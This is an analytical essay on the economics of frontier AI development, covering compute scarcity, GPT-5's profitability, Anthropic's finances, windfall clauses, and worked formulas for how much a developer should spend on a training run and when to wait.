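A shortage of chips makes copying less useful. A rival with a perfect copy of the leading model still needs computing capacity to run it for millions of customers. Demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Ben Cottier estimates on the same page that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A Chinese imitator that relied on Huawei's site could serve only a small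 part of the market.

When capacity is scarce, the price of AI work can stay well above the cost of running the model. *Revenue per megawatt*, a post on investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, quotes chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million and has brought Anthropic as much as $50 million in revenue. In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar it earned.

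However, chip makers and cloud companies can take much of the benefit of scarcity by raising their own prices. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and it blamed the change mainly on expensive short-term computing. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, partly to replace those short-term contracts with cheaper capacity. These commitments secure chips that its rivals then can't use, but they also leave Anthropic with costs it can no longer cut if demand falls. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time.

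Developers can use records of how people use a model to find and correct its failures, which makes it more useful to customers and may give them a reason to stay. A business may also connect a model to its files and software and train its staff to work with it, which makes switching expensive. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, suggest that this effect would grow if models could keep learning on the job. An AI accountant with three years' experience of one company's books would be hard to replace with a slightly more capable model that had never worked on them. Developers would have less of an advantage if customers could take the data to another supplier.

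AI that speeds up its owner's research would be a more powerful form of protection. The leader would use its model to build a better one sooner, then use that one to move further ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Anthropic's core business plan depends on this, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. But a lead grows this way only if the leader's research speeds up more than everyone else's. If three companies reach the same point within a few months, all three may improve faster without any pulling away. Experiments also need chips, so a rival with more computing power could overtake a company with a slightly better AI researcher.

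A developer could also keep its best model for internal use, so that competitors couldn't distill it from its answers. Instead of selling AI labour to accounting firms for a few thousand dollars per worker, the developer could open an accounting firm, charge slightly less than its human competitors, and keep most of the saving on labour. But it would take time to win clients, obtain licences and accept legal responsibility in every industry it entered. While it kept the model to itself, it would also give up the revenue from selling access, and rivals would be catching up. Internal use makes most sense if the developer has a long lead or if the model is worth more for the developer's own research than as a product.

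### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Sevilla and colleagues tried to work out whether GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025, had earned back its cost. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so they counted everything it sold in those four months, including older models. Their figures come from press reports and company statements.

They put revenue at about $6 billion. Computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or a margin of about 30%. Their 90% interval for the margin is 25% to 45%. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%. Staff who worked on running the models rather than on research cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and legal, office and administrative expenses $0.2 billion. After those costs, OpenAI roughly broke even. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under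 a separate agreement, which pushed it into a loss.

None of these figures includes research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, two and a half times the gross profit it made in the four months afterwards. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as the main model to cover the spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

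The least certain step is deciding which research to count. Some work done for GPT-5 also helped with later models, which would lower GPT-5's fair share of the cost, but GPT-5 also relied on research from before those four months. The gross margin depends on how free users are counted, since they accounted for 40 to 50% of the computing used to serve customers and one could treat that expense as advertising. Excluding it from the cost of serving customers would raise gross profit to nearly $4 billion and the margin to more than 60%, but the model would still not have earned back $5 billion.

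GPT-5 is also weak evidence of the highest margin a developer could earn, because OpenAI was giving its product to hundreds of millions of people in the hope of charging some of them later or showing them advertisements. Sevilla and colleagues note that an unprofitable model can still be a good investment if it attracts customers and investors for the next one. They also expect that a few large companies could earn good profits because customers would have few alternatives.

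### The argument that each model pays for itself

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for a much more expensive successor. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, Amodei gave a simplified example in which every model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice its training cost during the following year.

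| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year even though both models already on sale have earned twice what they cost to train. Amodei expects the pattern to end in one of two ways. If models become too large to scale further, training costs will level off and the company will become very profitable. If models stop improving first, the company will lose what it spent on the last model and return to its earlier size.

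*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* notes that the example assumes each model brings in about twice its training cost, and that customers value each improvement enough to keep that ratio while costs rise tenfold. The article adds that an open model of similar quality could end the period of high prices before the developer recovers its money.

The example also leaves out the cost of serving customers, which would turn its profit into a loss at GPT-5's gross margin of 30%. A model that cost $1 billion to train and brought in $2 billion would make a gross profit of $0.6 billion, and so lose $0.4 billion overall. It would need revenue of $3.3 billion to break even. Amodei acknowledged the cost of serving customers but didn't think it changed the picture much. A developer that earns twice its training cost needs a gross margin of at least 50% to avoid a loss. GPT-5's revenue was only about 1.2 times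 the research spending that Sevilla and colleagues set against it.

Anthropic's results for 2026 are better evidence for Amodei's side. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. This was after paying for that quarter's research, so its current models were earning enough to cover work on their successors. The company made a loss in the third quarter, but this included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Two quarters are a short record, and revenue grew by 144% in one of them, which would make almost any business's results look better.

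Even if the argument is right about past models, the last model could lose more than the earlier ones earned. In Amodei's example, the first two models earn $1.1 billion more than their training cost, before the cost of serving customers. The third costs $10 billion to train. If it earns nothing, the loss is about nine times the gain from the first two. A training run meant to produce human-level AI would probably be the most expensive in its series, so profits on earlier models are weak evidence that it would pay for itself.

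### Taxes, seizure and promises to share

A government can reduce the share of the value a developer keeps by taxing its profits after a training run succeeds. An ordinary profit tax need not discourage training much. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, but companies can deduct their costs. If a developer can deduct the full cost of a run whether or not it succeeds, the tax reduces the expected gain and the expected cost by the same proportion, so a run that was worth paying for before tax still is. This works best for a company such as Google, which has other profits to deduct the cost from. A start-up may wait years for the benefit and gets nothing if it goes bankrupt. A special tax on only the winner's profits would discourage both kinds of company, because those that tried and failed would get nothing back.

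A government might also take over a successful developer, or force it to share its model, if human-level AI looked too dangerous or powerful to leave in private hands. Courts could block such a move. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful two months later. But investors still have to account for the risk in advance. If a company sees a 20% chance that the government will take its model and pay back only its costs, it should reduce the profit it expects from success by about a fifth.

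Developers can also give up some of the profit voluntarily. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of world output, which is now about $1.1 trillion a year. Because such profits are unlikely, making the promise costs a company very little. It would also hardly affect what the company should pay for a training run, unless most of the expected return came from those rare cases, as it does for some investors in human-level AI.

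Anthropic has a looser obligation as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect most of its board. The directors could therefore choose safety or wider access over profit, but the legal form doesn't limit what shareholders may earn.

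In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Under this cap, an investor who gave the project a 1% chance of success could at best expect to break even.

Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would drop the cap. He said it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate human-level AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition makes profits less likely to reach the cap, but the cap reduces investors' returns only if profits do reach it. Removing it therefore helps investors mainly if one company pulls far ahead, which is the case the cap was designed for. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of them, and a right to more if the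 share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

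## Calculating the most one developer should pay

Ajeya Cotra outlined a way to calculate this limit in 2020, while forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She had used a round number, 1% of the output of the largest national economy, as the most anyone would spend on one training run. When a reader questioned it, she suggested instead calculating what a rational company should be willing to invest from three estimates: how much the world would gain from a transformative model, how much of that gain the company that trained it would keep as profit, and how large the leading company would be by then.

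The first estimate follows almost directly from Cotra's definition of transformative AI. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, she said it would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. World output would rise from about $110 trillion a year to $220 trillion in two and a half years, compared with about $118 trillion under ordinary growth. The gain at that point would be roughly $100 trillion a year.

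In the same interview, Cotra said she would also want to know how uncertain a company would still be when it had to decide. Her own spending figures applied only to people who believed they had "a good shot at some crazy AI system". A company has to put a number on that shot, which leads to this formula:

limit = rise in the chance of success caused by the run × prize

The prize is the profit the company would earn if the run succeeded, discounted to today's value for delay and risk. The most the company should pay for a better run is the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of success. If a cheap run has a 4% chance of success and an expensive one has a 10% chance, the company should pay at most 6% of the prize for the upgrade.

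### A worked example

Suppose human-level AI does a quarter of the world's paid work, for which employers now pay $12.5 trillion a year out of a total wage bill of about $50 trillion. Competition lets the developer charge only a tenth of the wages it replaces, so its revenue is $1.25 trillion a year. If 40% of that is profit, it earns $0.5 trillion a year. The profit starts in the third year after the company commits its money and ends after the fifth, when rivals catch up. At a discount rate of 15%,

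prize = 0.5 ÷ 1.15³ + 0.5 ÷ 1.15⁴ + 0.5 ÷ 1.15⁵ ≈ $0.863 trillion

If the run raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the company should pay at most about $86 billion for it. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Prize | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $863 billion | $86 billion |
| The run adds 1 point to the chance, not 10 | $863 billion | $8.6 billion |
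| Profit lasts half a year, not three years | $164 billion | $16 billion |
| Profit lasts ten years | $1.9 trillion | $190 billion |
| Profit starts in year 8, not year 3 | $429 billion | $43 billion |
| Discount rate of 30% | $537 billion | $54 billion |
| AI does all paid work | $3.5 trillion | $345 billion |

Some of the original inputs are generous. The assumed profit of 40% of revenue is higher than the 30% gross margin OpenAI made while GPT-5 was its main model, and no AI company has yet kept a lead for the assumed three years. But AI that did all cognitive work would replace about $31 trillion of wages, two and a half times the $12.5 trillion assumed here.

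Because the inputs multiply, modest pessimism about several of them greatly reduces the limit. With a 1% chance and a half-year lead, the limit falls to $1.6 billion, and the most expensive runs of 2026 may already have cost more than that.

The formula also leaves out what a failed run is worth. A model that falls short of human level can still attract customers, as today's models do. If its profits would have a present value of $20 billion, the limit rises by $18 billion, because the company has a 90% chance of ending up with that model. The limit applies only to money the company couldn't recover, so the company could pay much more for a cluster with resale value.

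### The best amount to spend

A company that pays its limit gains nothing on average. It would do better to spend the amount that maximizes the expected prize minus the cost. That amount depends on how fast the chance of success rises with spending.

Suppose each tenfold rise in spending adds 10 points to the chance, so that

chance = constant + 0.1 × log₁₀(spending)

The company should keep adding money until the last dollar raises the expected prize by exactly one dollar. On this curve, an extra dollar raises the chance by 0.1 ÷ (spending × ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3. Multiplying that by the prize and setting the result equal to one gives

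best amount = 0.1 × prize ÷ ln 10 ≈ $37 billion

The next table assumes that a $10 billion run would have a 5% chance of success.

| Spending | Chance of success | Expected prize | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | $43 billion | $33 billion |
| $37 billion | 10.7% | $92 billion | $55 billion |
| $100 billion | 15% | $129 billion | $29 billion |
| $143 billion | 16.6% | $143 billion | none |
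| $200 billion | 18% | $155 billion | −$45 billion |

A $100 billion run would still be better than no run. But it would cost $63 billion more than the $37 billion run and raise the expected prize by only $37 billion. A board that asks only whether a run is worth its price could therefore approve one nearly four times too large.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose the company knew that no run below $80 billion could work, that an $80 billion run had a 10% chance, and that spending more would not raise that chance. The best amount would then be $80 billion, close to the limit. If the threshold were $100 billion, the best amount would be zero. The smooth curve makes sense only when the company doesn't know where the threshold is and considers each tenfold range about equally likely to contain it.

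The curve also can't hold at every level of spending, because it eventually gives chances below 0% or above 100%. And it relates the chance to money, although computation is what improves a model, and buying chips in a hurry raises their price. If ten times the money bought only five times the computation, each tenfold rise in spending would add about 7 percentage points instead of 10, and the best amount to spend would fall to $26 billion.

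### Estimating the chance of success

A developer can't use scaling laws to predict whether a larger run will reach human level. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the trends in computing, spending and test scores to the end of the decade but does not predict when AI will match a skilled person at every cognitive task. Existing tests may leave out the parts of human work that are hardest for AI. On some tasks, larger models had so far shown little improvement, so there was no trend to extend. New training methods can also change the trends suddenly, as happened when developers started training models to reason at length before answering.

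Cotra instead used her comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation a transformative model might need. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was based on one human brain developing to adulthood. Estimates based on training a model roughly the size of a brain ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and the highest estimate was based on repeating the work of evolution. Her combined estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

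Uncertainty this wide is one reason to assume that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the requirement were equally likely to lie anywhere in 22 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase would add about 4.5 percentage points. With the $863 billion prize, the best amount to spend would then be about $17 billion. Adding 10 points each time is equivalent to spreading the uncertainty over only ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's actual estimate gave less weight to the lowest requirements, so the first few tenfold increases would add less than those in the middle of the range.

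She also told Filan that raising the initial spending in her forecast from $1 billion to $100 billion raised the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. This roughly approximates the curve, at 3.5 points for each tenfold rise in spending, and would put the best amount at about $13 billion. Going up to $100 billion would be a bad investment, since the 7 extra points are worth only $60 billion. However, her forecast covered everyone's runs over five years, and its assumptions date from 2020.

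Cotra also used companies' behaviour as evidence. She thought it very unlikely that a million-dollar run could produce transformative AI, because so many people could already have paid for one. She did not draw the same conclusion about a $30 billion run. People who expected transformative AI within about five years told her that she trusted markets too much. Her argument is convincing for sums that many companies can easily afford, but a company considering the largest run in history learns little from nobody having tried it.

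Other forecasts from the period were far lower. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the chance that any developer would succeed within 20 years below 1%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI. A single training run would have only part of that chance, so at the example's prize it would justify spending less than $8.6 billion, and perhaps only a small fraction of that.

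When directors can't agree on a training run's chance of success, it may be easier to calculate the chance at which the run breaks even, then argue about whether the real chance is higher or lower. A run that costs $3 billion, around the top of the range for 2026, needs only a 0.35% chance of winning the $863 billion prize to break even, even if a failed run is worthless. But people are poor at telling a chance of one in 300 from one in 3,000, and a large enough prize can make almost any run look worthwhile.

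### Epoch AI's calculation for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculates that the largest training run companies could physically carry out by the end of the decade is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 4,000 times the largest run as of 2024. Such a run would need the equivalent of 30 million Nvidia H100 chips for three months. The hardware would cost about $200 billion, or half as much if the run lasted twice as long.

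With the prize in the example, the company would need a 23% chance of success to justify the run if the cluster were worthless after a failure. If the cluster instead lost value evenly over four years and the company could rent it out for the rest of that time, the run would use up only $12.5 billion of the cluster's value, and a 1.4% chance would be enough.

The report gives two arguments that someone might pay. In the first, it estimates that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year and concludes that investing trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that would make economic sense. This is true if success is certain. With the timing and discount rate of the worked example, a $2 trillion investment would then pay for itself if it earned profits of $1.2 trillion a year, or 2% of the world's wages. With a 10% chance of success, the profits would have to equal 19% of those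 wages, a far larger share than innovators have usually kept.

Epoch AI's other argument is a calculation of what a whole country should sacrifice to get full automation sooner. Imagine a typical household whose consumption stays level until automation arrives and then becomes unlimited. The household would accept lower consumption in the meantime if it had to wait for less time. If it gives up just enough to be equally satisfied with either date, then

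consumption with early automation ÷ consumption with late automation = ((1 − β^(T₁+1)) ÷ (1 − β^(T₂+1)))^(1/γ)

T₁ and T₂ are the early and late arrival times in years. β is how much the household values next year's well-being compared with this year's, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as the household gets richer. If automation arrives in 20 years instead of 30, with β at 0.98 and γ at 1, the ratio is 0.74, so the household would give up 26% of its consumption every year until automation arrived. Epoch AI estimates that this is about $4.7 trillion a year for the United States.

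Epoch AI describes its assumptions as aggressive, and small changes to them affect the result. If γ is 2, the household gives up 14%. If it discounts the future at 15% a year, as the company in the worked example does, it gives up only 4%, because it cares little about anything 20 years away. Unlike a company, the household is certain that its sacrifice will bring automation forward by ten years, and it receives the entire benefit. Epoch AI leaves open whether companies or governments would pay for such large training runs.

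### Bankruptcy and caution

Under the formula, a 10% chance of $863 billion is worth the same as about $86 billion in cash. A risk-neutral buyer would be indifferent between the two. Shareholders who own small stakes in hundreds of companies are fairly close to risk-neutral, since one company's failure costs them little. But diversification protects them less when their other companies depend on the same bet. If large training runs stopped paying off, chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers would all lose value too. Managers and employees are more exposed than diversified shareholders because their jobs depend on a single company.

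Cotra told Filan that people are "pretty risk averse at these sums", though she didn't estimate how much this would reduce spending. A common way to model caution is to assume that the owners value every doubling of their wealth equally, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. If the company is worth W before the run, the most it should pay is then the x that solves

0.1 × ln(W − x + 863) + 0.9 × ln(W − x) = ln(W)

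with all amounts in billions of dollars.

| Value of the company before the run | Most it should pay |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $22 billion |
| $1 trillion | $63 billion |
| $4 trillion | $79 billion |
| Any value, if risk-neutral | $86 billion |

One way to use Cotra's estimate of the company's size is to adjust the maximum payment for risk. A very large company can pay almost as much for the training run as a risk-neutral buyer would, while a start-up with the same potential payoff and chance of success should pay about a quarter as much as the large company.

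The possibility of bankruptcy can also make shareholders reckless, because they can't lose more than their stake. Suppose a company worth $20 billion borrows $66 billion for an $86 billion run. If the run fails, the shareholders lose their $20 billion and the lenders lose their $66 billion. If it succeeds, the shareholders repay the loan and keep almost $800 billion. Ignoring interest, the run is worth it for the shareholders at a 2.5% chance of success, but for shareholders and lenders together only at 10%. Lenders who understood the odds would refuse or demand a large part of the prize, so shareholders could make this bet only if lenders misjudged the run or expected a government to rescue the company.

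### What human-level AI would do to interest rates

The 15% discount rate in the example assumes that financial markets continue to work roughly as they do now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they wouldn't if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

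r = ρ + g ÷ σ

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Fear of extinction would raise the rate too, since people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save.

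Higher interest rates reduce the prize. If the 15% discount rate consists of 2% interest and 13% compensation for risk, then 31% interest would raise it to 44%. Applied from the first day, this rate would reduce the prize to $364 billion and the limit to $36 billion. However, growth would probably speed up only once the AI was on sale. If the higher rate applied only after the third year, the prize would be $716 billion, just 17% less than at a constant 15%. The reduction is smaller when the company's lead is short, because it collects its profit before the higher rate has applied for long. A business that expected to earn the same profit every year forever would lose two thirds of its value if the rate rose from 15% to 44%.

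Chow and colleagues find that inflation-adjusted interest rates have usually been higher when forecasters expected faster growth. Their evidence comes from inflation-linked government bonds and from forecasts for 89 countries, but forecasters didn't expect growth close to 30% in any of those countries. They also acknowledge that rates could fall if AI made the future much less certain, because people save more when they fear ending up poor.

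In a newer model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans drops to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, and those who rely on safe bonds may end up with less to spend. The lower safe rate wouldn't make a training run much more attractive, because the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. At a discount rate of 20%, the prize in the example would be $731 billion, and investors would presumably demand a higher return from an all-or-nothing training run than from the average share.

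So far, bond prices don't show the simple effect that Chow and colleagues predicted. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at American government bonds around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, which suggests investors were responding to news about AI progress. But Andrews and Farboodi can't tell why rates fell. Investors may have expected slower growth in consumption, a more uncertain future, a shift of wealth towards people who buy safe bonds, or a government better able to pay its debts.

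For the company in the example, a 0.1-point change in interest rates would alter the prize by only about 0.3%, or $3 billion. Whether rates rise or fall matters more when using investors' behaviour to estimate the chance of success. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses the absence of high interest rates as evidence that investors don't expect such AI. That evidence is much weaker if good news about AI can lower rates.

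### Whether companies would follow the calculation

In the discussion of Cotra's forecast in 2020, one commenter expected companies to spend more than the calculation would justify. One of Microsoft's owners, for example, chose to spend some of the wealth the company created on global development, which did nothing for Microsoft's profits. Similarly, if money for transformative AI came from a budget for charity or exploration, investors might not require it to pay back on schedule. Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational but expected it to be too low, because the profits could be larger than any company had ever earned and companies might be unable to raise enough capital.

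The commenter's argument fits the way some AI companies began. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and Anthropic's directors may legally put the company's stated purpose ahead of profit. Cotra's argument seems to fit the calculations better. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used up no more than $3 billion of hardware and energy, less than a tenth of the best amount in the worked example. But with a 1% chance of success and a half-year lead, $3 billion would be nearly twice the limit, unless sales of the resulting model made up the difference.

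Part of Cotra's case concerns ability to pay, though, and a company that spends all it can raise isn't being irrational.

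## Spending in stages and the case for waiting

Developers can usually spend in stages, whereas the previous section treated a training run as a single purchase that either produces human-level AI or fails. They can train small models before a large one, sell each model while they prepare the next, and reuse the chips if a run goes badly. Because they can stop after a bad result, it may be worth starting a project that would be too expensive to commit to all at once.

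### Small runs before large ones

Scaling laws let OpenAI test much of its plan for GPT-4 before paying for the full run. It fitted the results of smaller models to the curve

error = a × computation^b + c

where b is negative and c is the error that would remain however large the run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. Those predictions were good for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

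Trial runs are cheap compared with the run they help plan. If each run is a hundredth the size of the next, a $10 billion run needs trials costing $100 million and $1 million, which add about 1% to the total cost. Larger gaps are risky when the aim is to predict test scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on one benchmark were reliable only if the largest trial model was trained with at least about a hundredth of the final model's computation.

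Trials can also mislead a developer that runs too few. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with many different settings, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't fit a usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Customers pay for models that can do tasks, so a developer needs to know more than what a model's error will be.

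Selling a model provides the rest, along with money for the next one. OpenAI used a very large training run for GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025, and the model seems to have disappointed the company. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI probably used less computation to train its next main model, GPT-5. Changing course would have been much harder if OpenAI had already committed to a run ten times larger than GPT-4.5's.

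Buying chips gradually is also cheaper. Under *GATE*'s default settings, each chip costs about twice the normal price if the stock of chips grows by a quarter in a year, and ten times the normal price if it doubles. Growing by a quarter each year would nearly double the stock in three years.

### Reusing or reselling the cluster

If a training run fails, the owner can still use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. SpaceX, which built data centres for its own models, now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Many others could rent chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

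How much the owner recovers depends on why the run failed. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which its owner can sell to another steel company, but not for much if demand for steel has fallen. Similarly, a developer's rivals will rent its cluster if the run failed because of the developer's own mistake, but they may all have spare chips if it failed because larger models have stopped getting better.

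In the first section's example, a 100-day run on a $50 billion cluster cost $3.7 billion, provided the chips kept their value for other uses. If a quarter of failed runs coincided with a slump that made the chips worthless, the average loss per failure would be about $15 billion.

### Waiting for news

A company should sometimes delay a purchase even when the expected profit exceeds the cost, although business schools often teach that it should buy whenever that is true. Dixit and Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* that waiting can be better when a purchase is hard to undo and the buyer could get more information first, because buying now gives up the chance to avoid the purchase if the news is bad. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, after options, the financial contracts that give someone the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

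Pindyck's 1990 paper illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, even though the company loses a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the company should build at once. McDonald and Siegel found that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

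Suppose the company in the previous section is considering an $80 billion run with a 10% chance of winning the $863 billion prize. Its experts are evenly split between those who think the chance is 20% and those who think it is zero, and a year's research by others will show who is right. If waiting costs the company its first year of profit, the expected gain is $6 billion from buying now and $19 billion from waiting. For a $10 billion run with the same odds, buying now is better, with an expected gain of $76 billion compared with $49 billion from waiting. Option value therefore matters most when the price is close to the maximum the company should pay.

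An investor can learn some things about a project only by starting to spend on it. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, describes a project worth $2.80 whose first phase costs $1. There is a 50% chance that this phase completes the project and a 50% chance that a second phase, costing $4, is needed. The average cost of finishing is $3, so a company that commits to finishing loses $0.20 on average. But a company that stops if the first phase isn't enough pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an average gain of $0.40.

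He contrasts this with a project worth $3.20 that costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, whatever the company does. Starting now earns $0.20, while waiting to see the price earns $0.60 on average.

A developer of human-level AI faces both kinds of uncertainty. The only way to find out how much computation human-level AI needs is to train models, which is a reason to start with a modest run. But the developer also has a reason to delay the expensive run, because chip prices will change whether or not it trains anything.

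### What a year's delay saves and costs

Even without any news, waiting makes a run cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about a third a year (1.35-fold) and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold. A $10 billion run would therefore cost

$10 billion ÷ (1.35 × 3) ≈ $2.5 billion

a year later, a saving of $7.5 billion.

In the worked example, the company earns profits for three years before rivals catch up. If it arrives a year late, it loses the first year's profits, which are worth $329 billion today. With a 10% chance of success, the expected loss is $33 billion, more than four times what it would save by waiting, so the company shouldn't wait. Faster technical progress wouldn't change this, because a delay can't save more than the $10 billion the training run costs.

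Waiting becomes the better choice if the run adds less than about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of success, or if it adds 10 points but costs more than about $44 billion. Waiting also costs less if rivals are far behind. If the company would still get three full years of profit, just a year later, the expected loss from waiting falls to $11 billion, and waiting would be better if the run added less than 6.7 points.

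The company could also wait and spend the full $10 billion on a run that is effectively four times larger. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, as on the previous section's curve, the larger run would add about 6 points. The table compares the expected gains in today's money at a discount rate of 15%. The second column uses the 5% chance of success for a $10 billion run on that curve.

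| Plan | 10% chance if run now | 5% chance if run now |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $10 billion now | $76 billion | $33 billion |
| Wait a year and do the same run for $2.5 billion | $51 billion | $25 billion |
| Wait a year and spend $10 billion on a larger run | $77 billion | $50 billion |
| Spend $10 billion now and, if that fails, $10 billion a year later | $101 billion | $57 billion |

Waiting to do a larger run is about as good as running now if a run now has a 10% chance of success, and much better if the chance is 5%. But trying once now and once more a year later beats both, because the company keeps its chance of an early success and also benefits from a year of technical progress.

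The savings from waiting are less certain than the formula suggests. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 would cancel most of a year's improvement in hardware. The savings depend even more on the forecast of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed progress of about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about threefold a year. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, waiting a year would save $4.3 billion.

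A company that waits may also be unable to start when it wants to. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that connecting to the American grid can take more than five years in some regions, and that buyers wait four to seven years for new gas turbines. Off-grid solar panels and batteries were rarely the cheapest source of energy for AI data centres, but one such design became the cheapest option in 85% of American locations once the paper included the value of the computing lost while a site waits for electricity. That share fell to 55% if gas turbines arrived sooner. Since the savings from waiting come from chips and algorithms, a company could secure land and power early and order the chips as late as possible.

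### The longest training run

Technical progress also limits how long one run should last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, while starting later gives the developer better chips and algorithms. If a dollar buys g more effective computation each year, compounded continuously, the total by the deadline is proportional to

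e^(g × start time) × (deadline − start time)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years.

Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 3.6 years if only hardware improves. Adding better algorithms reduces it to 1.2 years, and adding a budget that grows while the developer waits reduces it further to 6.5 months. If the developer can add new chips during the run, it has less reason to wait for a larger budget, and the limit rises to 10.2 months.

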